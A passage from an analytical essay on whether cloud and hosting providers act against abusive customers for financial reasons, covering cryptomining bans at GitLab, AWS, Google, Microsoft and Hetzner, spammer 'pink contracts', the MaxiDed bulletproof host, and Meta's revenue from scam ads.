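Lost sales explain very little of the providers' motives. A miner who gets $1 of coins from $56 of computing would never have bought that computing at the listed price. The providers lost staff time, the goodwill of other users and the money they spent running the machines. One way to separate non-payment from the other motives is to ask which complaints would have disappeared if the miners had paid full metered prices.

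| Complaint | Who made it | Would full metered payment remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | GitLab, SourceHut | Yes |
| Slow builds for others | GitLab, Travis CI, SourceHut | Mostly, because the income pays for more machines |
| Staff time | GitLab, SourceHut | Mostly, because there is less reason to search for miners |
| Broken rules or trust | LayerCI, freedesktop.org | No |
| Dislike of cryptocurrency | DeVault | No |

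Harm to other users is the best alternative explanation, and it was the only one Travis CI gave. But the queues were long largely because the computing was free, and few miners would have rented the same machines at metered prices. Charging for use therefore shortens the queues, so even a provider that cares only about its other users has a reason to do it. Flat-rate accounts can help distinguish the two explanations, because a miner on such an account can pay the bill and still fill the queue.

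Fraud is hard to separate from non-payment on the build services, because people opened multiple accounts to get more free computing. The two are easier to separate with hijacked accounts, where the victim of the fraud may end up paying. Platt's case and Google's conditions both suggest that providers act more slowly on fraud alone than on an unpaid bill.

Some of the restrictions might have come even without miners. Geerling, in *Travis CI's new pricing plan threw a wrench*, notes that the software company Idera bought Travis CI in January 2019 and that layoffs followed a month later. The 2020 announcement also changed prices for Mac builds and for large customers, which had little to do with abuse. SourceHut had always intended to charge for its services eventually. If miners were partly an excuse to raise prices, money was still the motive, but the episode is weaker evidence of how firmly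 providers act against abuse.

Providers still had other reasons to restrict mining after they dealt with the unpaid bills. GitLab defines abuse of its build machines as using them for anything other than their intended purpose, and gives mining as an example. The definition does not mention payment. In October 2022, DeVault (2022) announced that SourceHut would remove cryptocurrency projects. Two months later, Microsoft banned even paying customers from mining on its cloud without prior approval, SiliconANGLE reported in *Microsoft bans cryptocurrency mining on Azure without pre-approval* (2022).

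Premise 1 therefore needs narrower wording. Providers objected to heavy use at their own expense by people who would probably never become customers, not to all non-payment. GitLab, for example, still gave 400 free minutes to new users with a card, and it exempted members of its education and open-source programs from the card check. Such heavy use was likely the main reason for the crackdown at the commercial build services, but a miner who paid in full would still have broken some providers' rules and offended at least one founder.

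## Miners who paid

Premise 2 is that providers were more lenient when miners paid. For several years AWS forbade mining only under its free offers, which fits the premise well. But by the end of 2022 most large providers had banned mining for paying customers too, and AWS later did the same. The German host Hetzner went further and blocked more than 1,000 rented servers whose users were not mining in the usual sense.

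### How AWS's terms changed

AWS's free tier terms have banned mining since 2018, but its terms for paying customers did not mention it for years afterward. Diffchecker's *AWS terms and conditions*, a user's comparison of archived copies of AWS's Service Terms from March and August 2022, shows no mining clause among the general terms in either version. In December 2022, TechRadar reported that AWS allowed mining only on its paid tiers. Whether AWS allowed mining therefore depended only on whether the customer paid, which is the best support for premise 2 in any provider's written rules.

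If TechRadar described the earlier rules correctly, AWS introduced a clause against unapproved mining at some point between December 2022 and August 2025. Section 1.25 of the August 8, 2025 Service Terms forbade customers to mine "without our prior written approval". By May 11, 2026, AWS had deleted those words, leaving a ban with no exceptions. The stricter wording was still in place on October 2, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on cryptocurrency mining*.

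AWS's reasons for the ban on mining are unknown. *What's Changed*, its log of changes to the main customer agreement, does not mention mining in any entry up to June 2026, which is unsurprising because the ban is in a separate document. AWS may have wanted to reduce fraud, avoid disputes over hijacked accounts, or match its competitors, but there is no published evidence for any of these.

The clause also forbids customers from letting their own users mine. A build service that runs on AWS therefore has to keep miners off its machines, even if they pay it in full.

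The ban does not commit AWS to acting quickly. Under section 1.4 of the same terms, a customer has two business days after a notice to remove content that breaks the rules, although AWS can skip the notice if the content is illegal or may disrupt its services. If AWS treats mining software as ordinary content, a miner who gets the notice on a Friday morning can continue until Tuesday. On a server that costs $36 an hour, AWS would earn about $3,500 in those four days.

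### Microsoft and Google

Google banned mining by paying customers before Microsoft or AWS did. Google Cloud's April 2021 contract forbade mining without prior written approval. A separate item in the same list of restrictions forbade using the services in a way intended to avoid fees, so the mining ban must also have covered customers who paid.

Google's contract allows it to suspend a miner immediately. When a customer violates the acceptable use policy, Google usually requests a correction and waits 24 hours before suspending service. Google Cloud's 2026 policy covers spam, malware and fraud but not mining, which the main contract addresses. A paying miner could therefore lose service sooner than a spammer, although the contract also allows Google to suspend the spammer without waiting.

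Suspension is milder than termination, since Google promises to lift it once the customer fixes the problem. Until September 2026, a customer in material breach had 30 days after written notice to fix the breach before Google could end the contract on that ground. ConductAtlas records that Google can now terminate immediately if it reasonably decides that the breach can't be fixed. Miners can fix the breach by stopping, so the change probably matters little to them.

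Microsoft had already banned mining on its free tier, and it extended the ban to paying customers on December 1, 2022. Nobody outside the company seems to have noticed the change for about two weeks. SiliconANGLE reports that Microsoft listed mining with spam, malware and actions that could kill someone. A spokesperson said that mining could disrupt services for other users and was often linked to fraud, such as unauthorized use of customers' resources. Microsoft might approve mining for testing and research on security detection.

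The first of these reasons is rather weak. SiliconANGLE pointed out that Microsoft charges customers for the resources they use, so it was unclear why heavy use would be a problem. The Register, a technology news site, guessed that Microsoft feared miners would not pay their bills after cryptocurrency prices fell. TechRadar reported that Microsoft's notice to its resellers listed the ban among changes meant to limit "potential fraud damage" to customers' subscriptions, which supports the fraud explanation.

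| Provider and date | Rule for paying customers | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, April 2021 | Mining banned | Prior written approval |
| Hetzner, 2021 | Mining banned | None reported |
| AWS, August 2022 | No clause in the general terms | |
| Microsoft, December 2022 | Mining banned | Prior written approval, possible for security research |
| AWS, August 2025 | Mining banned | Prior written approval |
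| AWS, May 2026 | Mining banned | None |

Oracle and OVHcloud also had mining bans by December 2022, according to TechRadar, and SiliconANGLE lists DigitalOcean as well. Paying therefore no longer protects a miner under the written policies of most well-known providers.

### Hetzner and the Chia farmers

Hetzner's 2021 ban on cryptomining is unusual because it followed a rise in sales. According to TechRadar's *This top cloud hosting provider has banned cryptomining*, the company noticed a sudden increase in orders for servers with large hard drives. It also found several customers mining a new cryptocurrency called Chia with its Storage Boxes, which provide rented disk space over the network.

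Chia rewards disk space instead of processor time. Participants, usually called farmers, fill disks with precomputed data. The network regularly issues a challenge, and the farmer whose data contains the best answer wins new coins. A farmer's chance of winning is proportional to their share of the network's filled disk space, so farmers want as much cheap storage as possible and fill all of it.

Hetzner feared that this would shorten the lives of its drives and raise its maintenance costs. In its new terms for Storage Boxes, it gave a broader reason, which was to protect the performance and reliability of its network for customers. Some drive manufacturers also worried about wear and forbade using their disks for Chia.

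Bram Cohen, who created Chia, replied that the claim about burned-out drives was "for the most part" wrong. He had an interest in saying so, but his objection had some merit. Creating the data requires a lot of temporary writing, which wears out solid-state drives. After that, the farmer mostly reads small parts of the data, which causes much less wear on a hard disk. A farmer could also create the data elsewhere and upload the finished files to Hetzner.

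Whether Chia miners were profitable depended on how much they shortened the life of a drive. A $300 drive that lasts five years costs $5 a month. If Chia halved its life, the drive would cost $10 a month, and a storage plan that had earned a margin of $4 a month on it would lose $1 a month. If Cohen was right, the plan would still earn $4, and Hetzner turned away profitable customers.

Another possible reason, apart from wear, is that the demand may not last. A provider that buys extra drives for a sudden influx of farmers may need two or three years of rent to recover the cost. The farmers can cancel as soon as the coin's price falls, leaving the provider with drives that its other customers don't need. Hetzner did not give this reason, but it would make a host wary of a sharp rise in orders even when the customers pay.

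### Hetzner and the validators

In August 2022, Hetzner extended its objection to a much larger group of customers. A node on Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, is a computer that keeps a copy of the shared transaction record and checks new transactions. Some cryptocurrencies use proof of stake, in which participants called validators deposit coins for the right to approve transactions instead of racing to compute hashes. Neither a node nor a validator has to do the repeated guessing that makes proof-of-work mining use so much processing power.

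Hetzner told customers that its ban covered proof-of-work and proof-of-stake networks and any application even remotely related to mining. Running a single node broke the terms, as Fernau reported in *Data Giant Shocks Ethereum With Ban on Mining*. According to The Block's *Host of 10% of Ethereum nodes prohibits crypto usage, discussing consequences* (2022), Hetzner hosted 16 percent of the Ethereum nodes at hosting companies, or about 10 percent of all Ethereum nodes.

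Hetzner added that it knew it had many Ethereum customers and was still discussing internally what to do about them. It had not yet cut off these paying customers even though they were breaking its rules, which is some evidence of leniency. It may also have been ordinary caution, since many of them had probably never thought of themselves as miners.

The reported removals came about ten weeks later, on November 2, and affected a different network, Solana. CryptoSlate's *Cloud service provider Hetzner blocks access for Solana validators over TOS breach* quotes a post by SolBlaze, which operates a pool of staked coins, claiming that "thousands of validators" were offline. This was probably an exaggeration. The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access* reports more than 1,000 offline, with 22 percent of all staked coins, based on a public dashboard. ForkLog,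 using data from the same source, gives 20 percent.

An independent estimate supports the smaller number. Sam Padilla, who had tracked Solana's infrastructure through August, estimated that Hetzner hosted about 40 percent of Solana's validators and 20 percent of its staked coins, according to CryptoPotato. Some of the coins may have been offline for other reasons, because some validators are always down. The offline share later fell to 3.39 percent. If that is close to the normal level, Hetzner's block accounted for 17 to 19 percentage points of the earlier offline share.

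Hetzner locked the accounts. According to CryptoSlate, it told at least one validator's operator to remove all Solana activity to get the account unlocked. The company apparently wanted to keep the customer but not the workload.

It is unclear why Hetzner acted against Solana when its August statement had been mainly about Ethereum. One possibility is that Solana validators were worse customers at a fixed monthly price, because they generally need much more powerful servers and more bandwidth than Ethereum nodes. Another is that they were easier to find and block as a group.

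The block cost Hetzner some income, but not much relative to its size. Fernau writes that the company runs hundreds of thousands of servers. Even if it had only 200,000, and each of 1,000 validators had its own, the block affected half a percent of Hetzner's servers. The company could also rent the freed machines to other customers, some of whom might have been waiting.

CryptoPotato reported the day after the block that many validators were already running again at other providers, and ForkLog reported that the Solana network kept working throughout. In August, the Ethereum developer Guillaume Ballet had predicted that operators could easily switch to other machines if a host shut them out, and for Solana he was largely right. Hetzner's block kept an unwanted workload off its own servers but had almost no effect on the activity itself.

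### When the bill is paid but the customer still loses money

Hetzner's customers had paid what it asked, but a flat price can fall well short of what a constantly busy customer costs.

Suppose a host has a server with 32 processor cores and sells 100 accounts on it at $5 a month. Each account may use up to four cores at a time, so the host has sold 400 cores but owns 32. This is called overselling, and it normally works. If the average customer uses a fifth of a core, all 100 together use 20, which leaves 12 for busy moments.

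If one of the customers starts mining and uses four cores day and night, that customer uses as much as 20 ordinary customers, who would together pay $100 a month. The miner pays $5. Three such miners use up nearly all of the server's spare capacity, and the other 97 customers begin to notice delays. The host then has to buy another server sooner or lose customers. Under the decision rule, this avoidable cost is higher than the miner's price, so the margin is negative, as it is with a miner who pays nothing.

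Mining on a dedicated server doesn't crowd other customers, because only one customer uses the machine, but the provider still pays for the electricity. If constant mining adds 150 watts to the server's average draw, it uses about 110 extra kilowatt-hours a month. At 20 cents each, that is $22, which could easily be most of the margin on a server that rents for $50. Fans, drives and power supplies may also fail sooner.

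The CodeShip miners, who paid a small account fee and then ran at maximum capacity, were in the same position as the miner in this example. The Chia farmers were too, if Hetzner had counted on customers leaving much of their storage empty. A provider doesn't have to put principle ahead of profit to cut off such a customer.

A provider whose only problem is constant load could also throttle heavy miners or move them to metered prices instead of banning them. In 2026, AWS had a flat-rate plan for CloudFront, its web content delivery service, under which it could slow the service or require a different pricing arrangement if a customer exceeded the usage allowance. AWS, Google and Microsoft already charge most customers by the hour, so overselling explains very little of their bans.

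### When the payment may not last

Fraud better explains mining on the metered services. Mining at metered prices usually loses money, so a provider that finds a miner on a metered account has good reason to suspect that someone else is being charged or that the bill will go unpaid.

Attackers often automate part or all of their cryptomining attacks, according to Blockworks' *Google now offering $1M crypto mining attack protection*. The 65 percent in Google's report is the share of compromised accounts that were mining. The provider needs to know the share of mining accounts that are compromised, which depends on how many honest customers mine.

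Suppose a provider has a million accounts, one in 1,000 is compromised, and 65 percent of the compromised accounts mine. That makes 650 mining accounts. If one in 10,000 honest customers also mines, that adds about 100 more, so 87 percent of the mining accounts are compromised. If honest mining were ten times as common, the share would fall to 39 percent. Mining would still be a very strong warning sign, because only 0.1 percent of all accounts are compromised.

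Google's 65 percent may be too high, because victims notice the large bill that mining produces, while someone who quietly copies data from an account is less likely to appear in the statistics. But the share of compromised accounts among miners remains high under very different assumptions, because honest miners gain so little from renting a metered server.

A ban on mining makes it easier to act on this suspicion, because the provider only has to show that the account is mining, which software can often detect. Without a ban, it has to show that the card is stolen or risk cutting off an honest customer. In the decision rule, the ban lowers the cost of checking a customer. It also lowers the cost of mistakes, since a miner who paid honestly but loses service has still broken the contract.

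This makes the bans by Microsoft and Google less of a problem for premise 2. They apply to miners who pay, but they probably exist largely because of miners whose payments don't last. Honest miners lose access as a side effect, but there are so few of them that the provider gives up very little income.

A provider worried only about unpaid bills could let miners pay in advance. Google can already require this of customers it considers risky, yet its mining clause has no exception for prepayment. Microsoft's stated exception is for security research. Perhaps there are too few honest miners to justify writing a rule for them, or these companies dislike mining for other reasons, such as its effect on their reputations. A customer who prepays with stolen money would still be a problem.

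### SourceHut's objection to cryptocurrency itself

The economic explanations do not account for SourceHut's second ban. Its 2021 payment rule addressed miners on its free build service. The later rule applied to cryptocurrency and blockchain projects in general, including those that only stored code there. DeVault (2022), in *SourceHut terms of service updates, cryptocurrency-related projects to be removed*, gave them until January 1, 2023 to move elsewhere.

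DeVault's reasons were mostly moral. He associated cryptocurrency with ransomware, evasion of sanctions, wasted energy, and get-rich-quick schemes that exploit people in economic hardship. He wrote that hosting cryptocurrency projects exposed new victims to these scams. He also said that hosting them harmed SourceHut's reputation, which is partly a financial concern. But storing source code takes little computing, and he did not complain about the cost.

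SourceHut allowed exceptions to the rule. Developers whose projects did not share these problems could ask for permission or appeal a removal, and projects that merely accepted cryptocurrency donations could stay, although DeVault discouraged the practice. Developers who had to leave could export their data in standard formats.

SourceHut is the clearest case of a provider giving up possible income because of its owner's values, though it is a very small company. The amount at stake is unclear but was probably small, so the case doesn't show how much revenue a founder would sacrifice.

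### Hosts that accept such customers

Some hosts want the customers that others reject. In August 2022, Hetzner clarified that it considered blockchain uses a violation of its terms. One of the first people to publicize this was Maggie Love, a co-founder of W3bCloud, which Fernau describes as building data centers for the blockchain economy.

The Solana validators did not need a specialist. ForkLog reports that before the block, validators holding 65 percent of all staked coins used just Hetzner, Equinix and AWS. AWS's later ban covers mining, but validators on a proof-of-stake network don't mine in the ordinary sense, so AWS could keep hosting them without making an exception.

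Some data centers cater to proof-of-work miners, housing machines the miners own and charging mainly for electricity and space. Constant load is no problem for these businesses because they set their prices expecting every machine to run all the time. Ordinary hosts could do the same, but they ban miners instead of charging them more, which suggests that too few miners would pay a price that covered the hosts' costs.

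### Bans on paper and removals in practice

The written bans are little guide to how often providers remove miners who pay. AWS, Microsoft and Google do not appear to publish how many paying customers they have cut off for mining, how long those customers had been mining, or how many customers they have given approval to mine.

These companies can at least look for mining. Jess Leroy, a senior director at Google, told Weiss (2023) that the company's detection tools made it confident "in our ability to prevent crypto mining from happening". But he was describing Google's protection against hijackers. Google's contract gives it wide discretion over how to treat a customer who is knowingly mining and has paid every bill.

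SourceHut reported that by October 2022 it had banned only two users, one for harassing others and one for advocating child sexual abuse. According to a footnote, this figure counts accounts belonging to real people and excludes bulk spam registrations and mining abuse. DeVault described termination as a last resort, but he evidently did not apply this to miners. It is unclear from the footnote whether any of the miners had paid.

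Hetzner's removals are much better documented because a blockchain publicly records which validators are online, so outsiders could measure the effect within hours. An ordinary miner who loses a server leaves no such public record. Providers may have removed many paying miners without anyone outside noticing, or hardly any.

Premise 2 is therefore too simple. It fits AWS's rules until at least August 2022, and the ten weeks in which Hetzner seems to have left known violators running. But Hetzner also decided to ban the Chia farmers and block the validators, all of whom were paying customers. The evidence better supports a weaker premise, that payment protects an unwanted workload as long as the price covers the cost of constant use and the provider expects to keep the money. Even then, a provider whose owner has strong opinions may refuse the workload.

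## Harmful customers who paid and were kept

A paying miner mostly affects the company that hosts it, while spammers and fraudsters mostly harm other people. The first claim in Premise 3 is that companies tolerate spammers and fraudsters because they pay. The evidence comes from three kinds of seller: internet carriers that signed contracts with spammers around 2000, a server host that advertised what abuse it allowed, and Meta, which kept selling advertising to accounts it suspected of fraud.

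### Pink contracts

By 2000, internet carriers' usual terms forbade spam, but some carriers signed "pink contracts" that exempted a particular customer from the ban. According to the Jargon File's entry *pink contract*, they usually did so because they could charge a spammer much more than an ordinary customer.

PSINet, a large American carrier, had a contract with Cajunnet, a Louisiana marketing firm that openly admitted to spamming. LinuxSecurity's *PSINet cans spammer pledges reforms* reports that the news site CNET obtained an unsigned copy. A PSINet official then confirmed the contract existed. IT World Canada's *PSINet and AT&T caught serving up spam* cites the anti-spam group Spamhaus as saying the contract allowed Cajunnet to send unsolicited email directly from PSINet's network.

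AT&T had a contract with NevadaHosting, which ran websites on AT&T's network that were advertised by spam. The contract became public in early November 2000. In a letter to AT&T posted on Slashdot (2000), a reader took the contract to mean that AT&T was knowingly hosting such sites.

Both carriers blamed junior or inexperienced employees and said they had ended the contracts as soon as they discovered what the customers were doing. E-Commerce Times' *Major ISPs Boot Spammers*, however, reports that PSINet ended its contract after press reports exposed it. PSINet's explanation is also hard to accept in full. A PSINet lawyer handled the exemption, a written addendum permitting spam, so at least one employee must have known what Cajunnet wanted to do. It is less clear whether senior managers knew.

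The exemption also made the spammer harder to remove. The Lumber Cartel's *Pink contracts*, a glossary entry by anti-spam campaigners, says that some providers told complainants that a contract prevented them from closing the account. A provider that closed it anyway risked a lawsuit for breach of contract.

The people who received the spam bore most of the harm, along with the networks that had to carry and filter it. Some of the harm also reached the spammers' own carriers. In May 2001, the blocklist operator MAPS listed a range of AT&T's addresses after complaints about spam from them, according to *AT&T submitted to RBL*, a mailing list post by amar.

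Smaller companies made similar deals. Techdirt's *ISPs Signing Spammers To Pink Contracts* (2001) describes struggling internet service providers that charged spammers extra for the "risk". One resold service from a larger carrier, Verio, without telling Verio about the deal. The reseller collected the higher price, but the complaints went to Verio, which considered disconnecting the reseller.

The prices in these contracts are mostly unknown. In a 2004 discussion on NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, one participant gave $20,000 a month as the sort of fee that made a spammer hard to disconnect, however many complaints arrived. He was paraphrasing an argument he had heard from colleagues, so the figure is only a rough indication. Another participant regretted that it was often quicker to remove a customer for non-payment than for abuse, because fewer people object when there is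 no revenue to lose.

This is almost exactly what premise 3 predicts, though it is only the opinion of a few engineers. But the first engineer also said that, in his experience, spammers never paid their bills. He said they signed large contracts, and the carrier kept them for the expected income until it noticed they weren't paying. The decision rule counts only money received, but a sales department may act on the price in the contract.

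### A host that sold permission

Bulletproof hosts promise their customers that they will ignore abuse complaints. According to *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021), a study of one such host, older bulletproof hosts owned their network addresses, which made them easy to blocklist, and the carriers that connected them often ended their contracts after complaints. Newer hosts avoid both problems by renting servers from ordinary providers and reselling them.

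MaxiDed was one of the largest of these resellers. Dutch and Thai police seized its servers in May 2018. In *Platforms in Everything* (2019), Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues analyzed its records from January 2011 onward. They had the company's orders, prices, payments and support tickets, though for ethical reasons they did not analyze most of the messages. The records are probably genuine, because police had been tapping the customer database for more than two years before the seizure, and the tapped data matched the seized data.

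MaxiDed, which owned no network, ran an online marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers that they rented from ordinary providers. It took 20 percent of each sale. For each server, the merchant ticked boxes for the kinds of abuse that customers were allowed. Some kinds were too sensitive to advertise. When one of the researchers posed as a customer and asked for a server to host malware, spam and the controls of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), the operator replied that MaxiDed didn't list this publicly and sent links to suitable offers.

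The operators thus knew in general what they were selling, and sometimes knew the details. One customer whose server had stopped responding admitted to using it for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, and the operator reinstalled the server. Another customer lost service after complaints, and MaxiDed offered to restore it for an "abuse fee" of $300.

| What the server's terms allowed | Median price per month | Median lease | Ended early after complaints |
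|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 15.7% |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated or adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18.2% |
| Anonymous connections, automated file sharing | $55 | 90 days | 23.0% |
| Gambling, link spam, ignored copyright complaints, counterfeit drugs | $108 | 61 days | 19.6% |
| Scanning the internet for targets | $164 | 46 days | 15.4% |
| Forged addresses, typically for denial-of-service attacks | $174 | 31 days | 19.2% |

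The riskiest servers cost about 3.5 times as much as those that allowed no abuse. Hardware may explain some of this difference, since the table's prices appear to combine small virtual servers with whole machines. When Noroozian and colleagues separated the two, permission to commit abuse raised the median monthly price from $25 to $35 for a virtual server and from $95 to $146 for a whole machine. The extra $51 for a whole machine is about seven cents an hour.

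MaxiDed could charge so little for tolerating abuse because it bore little of the risk. Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the provider that owned the machine shut it down, so they rented the riskiest servers for only a month at a time. Merchants also competed heavily, and about 80 percent of the abuse-friendly offers never sold.

MaxiDed earned $3.4 million over about seven years. After paying merchants and providers, it had about $280,000 left, from which it still had to pay for staff, offices and equipment. Its owners made much more from DepFile, a file-sharing business they ran on servers rented through MaxiDed. DepFile, a major source of child sexual abuse material, made about $4.4 million and left some $400,000 of its MaxiDed invoices unpaid. MaxiDed, which sold servers for fraud and attacks, banned its other customers when they owed it money.

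### The ordinary providers behind MaxiDed

A bulletproof host such as MaxiDed has chosen to serve abusers, so its tolerance of them is weak evidence of how an ordinary provider would behave. But MaxiDed's servers came from 394 ordinary providers, which were paid their usual prices. Fifteen of these providers hosted half of the abuse-friendly servers MaxiDed sold.

Based on the shares in the table, these providers ended about 1,900 (20 percent) of the 9,425 abuse-friendly servers before their leases ran out. The other 80 percent ran for at least as long as the customer had paid. The share ended early was similar for all the risk groups, but the riskiest servers had much shorter leases, so providers removed them faster. Per day of the median lease, providers ended servers used with forged addresses about 3.6 times as often as servers whose terms allowed no abuse. This comparison is rough because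 many customers extended their leases.

Ordinary providers may have knowingly tolerated fewer than 80 percent of MaxiDed's abusers. Some customers probably did nothing worse than host adult films, which a provider might have allowed anyway. Many of the others may never have drawn a complaint. The researchers checked 985 server addresses for 2016 against blocklists, and the most that any one list flagged was 85.

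The providers would also have struggled to connect the servers to one another. The researchers looked up who had registered the addresses of a sample of servers at 22 reputable providers. The records named someone other than the provider in only 24 percent of cases, and never named MaxiDed. Each provider saw a few paying customers who drew occasional complaints, which was apparently not enough to make it investigate who was behind them.

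### Meta's scam advertisers

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sells advertising by auction. In late 2025, Reuters published a series of reports based on Meta's internal documents. The reports appear in full on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. The company estimated that it showed 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud, each day and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

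Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems calculated at least a 95 percent chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. Suspected fraudsters below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win an ad auction, which Meta called a "penalty bid". A small advertiser could receive at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some large accounts collected more than 500 strikes and stayed active.

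In the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million. That limit also counted revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake. Meta earned $3.5 billion in a typical six months from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk, so the team could have removed at most about 4 percent of that income.

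Meta's staff also compared this income with the likely penalties, almost exactly as the decision rule describes. They expected fines of up to $1 billion and concluded that the income from the legally risky ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to.

Users bore most of the harm. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that the company's platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. A British regulator found that Meta's platforms were involved in 54 percent of payment-related scam losses in 2023.

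Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view and that the 10.1 percent was a "rough and overly-inclusive" estimate that counted many legitimate ads. Meta later reached a lower figure but would not disclose it. Stone denied that the company acted only when forced, and said the 0.15 percent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta intended penalty bids to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and in its tests they reduced scam reports and slightly reduced total ad revenue.

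Meta's targets partly support him about the limit. It planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, which seems a far larger cut than a 0.15 percent limit would allow. But the two may be compatible, because when Meta removes an advertiser from an auction, the next bidder gets the slot and usually pays only somewhat less. Revenue from banned ads can therefore fall a lot while total revenue barely falls.

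The documents about Chinese advertisers are harder to explain away. Meta calculated that 19 percent of its revenue from China came from scams and other banned ads. A special team reduced this to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. Meta then told the team to pause its work and later disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share had risen again to about 16 percent. Stone said the team was always temporary. But in May 2025, when an employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind many of the violating ads, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

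Meta was also lenient toward fraudsters who did not have to buy ads. In 2023, its safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent. Unlike a cryptocurrency miner who occupies a whole processor, these fraudsters cost almost nothing to serve, so Meta had little financial reason to remove them. Indifference to victims may also explain some of its tolerance of fraudulent advertisers.

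Taiwan's regulators required platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser. Meta's staff understood that each unverified scam ad would bring a fine of $180,000 and calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, so Meta rushed to comply. Its systems then showed many of the blocked ads to users in other countries, which preserved much of the revenue and shifted the harm to those users.

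### Lawsuits and regulators since the reports

No court or regulator appears to have made a final ruling on whether Meta kept scammers for their money. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, sued in April 2026, according to Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*. Santa Clara County in California sued in May, alleging that Meta set limits to block anti-scam work that cost too much, according to CNA's *California county sues Meta over scam ads*.

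In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. The state is seeking penalties, restitution for victims and the profits Meta made from the ads, according to Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads*. Meta called the suit unfounded and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads over the past year.

Meta has done well against private plaintiffs in federal court. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed a suit over fraudsters' Facebook ads in June 2026. Another judge dismissed two proposed class actions over stock scams that had cost investors nearly $30 million. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that he relied on a recent ruling that federal securities law bars such state-law claims, so the dismissals leave open how Meta treated the scammers.

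In August, Meta sought to defeat a lawsuit over fake ads that used real financial advisers' faces by invoking Section 230, a US law that protects internet companies from liability for what others post. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* that the plaintiffs had already conceded a key point. If courts widely accept this defense, Meta will bear little of the harm from such ads in the United States.

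Penalties in the European Union may cost Meta more. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to users. According to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026), the Commission found that Meta had identified scam ads as a risk in four annual reports, but the risk stayed largely the same. Meta rejects the finding and can still contest it.

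The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue. On Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be about $9.9 billion, which is ten times the penalties its staff had expected and more than Meta takes in from the high-risk ads in a year.

### Charging more for risk

The carriers, MaxiDed and Meta all charged at least some risky customers more. In the decision rule, a surcharge raises *p*, which can make it worth keeping a customer the seller would otherwise remove. Suppose a customer on the $36 GPU server from earlier causes the provider $40 of harm an hour. With idle capacity and running costs of $4, the provider loses $8 an hour and will remove the customer. If it charges an extra $10 an hour, none of which goes to the victims, it earns $2 an hour and can keep the customer.

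A surcharge can also drive abusive customers away. If 100 scam ads bring in $1 each and a 30 percent surcharge makes 20 of them leave, the seller earns $104 instead of $100 and there are 20 fewer scams. If 30 leave, it earns $91. Meta's tests, as Stone described them, resemble the second case, because the surcharge reduced fraud a little at a small cost to Meta. Removing the suspects would have reduced fraud more.

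Surcharges also make the seller more dependent on its worst customers. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the ads from the Chinese company Beijing Tengze Technology broke Meta's rules against deception. The company was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers. Meta charged the company more and kept it as a customer, but later cut ties with it.

### Setting a high bar of proof

A seller seldom knows for certain that a customer is abusive. Let *x* be the probability that the customer is, *G* the seller's gain from removing an abusive customer, and *B* its loss from removing an honest one. Removal pays when

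*xG > (1 − x)B*

or, equivalently, when *x* is above *B/(B + G)*. A 95 percent bar makes sense if wrongly removing an honest customer costs the seller 19 times as much as it gains from correctly removing an abusive one.

Payment raises this bar because it reduces the gain from removing an abusive customer and increases the loss from removing an honest one. Suppose the customer on the $36 server causes the provider $34 of harm an hour if abusive and none if honest. If the provider has idle capacity, removing the customer loses it a margin of $32 an hour either way. Removal therefore gains the provider $2 an hour if the customer is abusive and loses it $32 if the customer is honest, so the bar is 94 percent. If the harm to the provider is below $32, removal is unprofitable even when abuse is certain. For an unpaid account on the same server, removing a miner saves $4 an hour. If removing an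 honest user costs the provider 40 cents an hour in lost future business, the bar is only 9 percent.

A high bar also protects honest customers. If Meta banned 100 advertisers who were each 80 percent likely to be fraudsters, it would cut off about 20 honest businesses, but leaving them all alone would let about 80 fraudsters continue. Which is worse depends on how much the fraudsters steal.

Part of the difference between Meta's limits for small and large advertisers may be fair, though it looks like favoritism. An account that runs 60 times as many ads will attract about 60 times as many mistaken flags, so a limit of eight flags for a small account and 500 for a large one could be similarly strict per ad. That reasoning doesn't apply to how Meta treated its largest Chinese agencies. When software flagged one of their ads, Meta left it up until an employee reviewed it, which could take days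 or never happen. When software flagged other advertisers' ads, Meta often took them down at once.

### Avoiding knowledge

A provider can also avoid finding out who its customers are. This saves the cost of checking and limits its exposure, since a provider that knowingly keeps an abuser usually risks more in court and in the press than one that can plausibly claim ignorance. Suppose an abuser costs the provider $2 an hour in harm while it doesn't know and $50 an hour once it does. On the $36 server, with idle capacity, the provider earns $30 an hour from an abuser it hasn't noticed. If it investigates, it has to remove the customer and loses that $30. A law that punishes only knowing help strengthens the incentive not to investigate.

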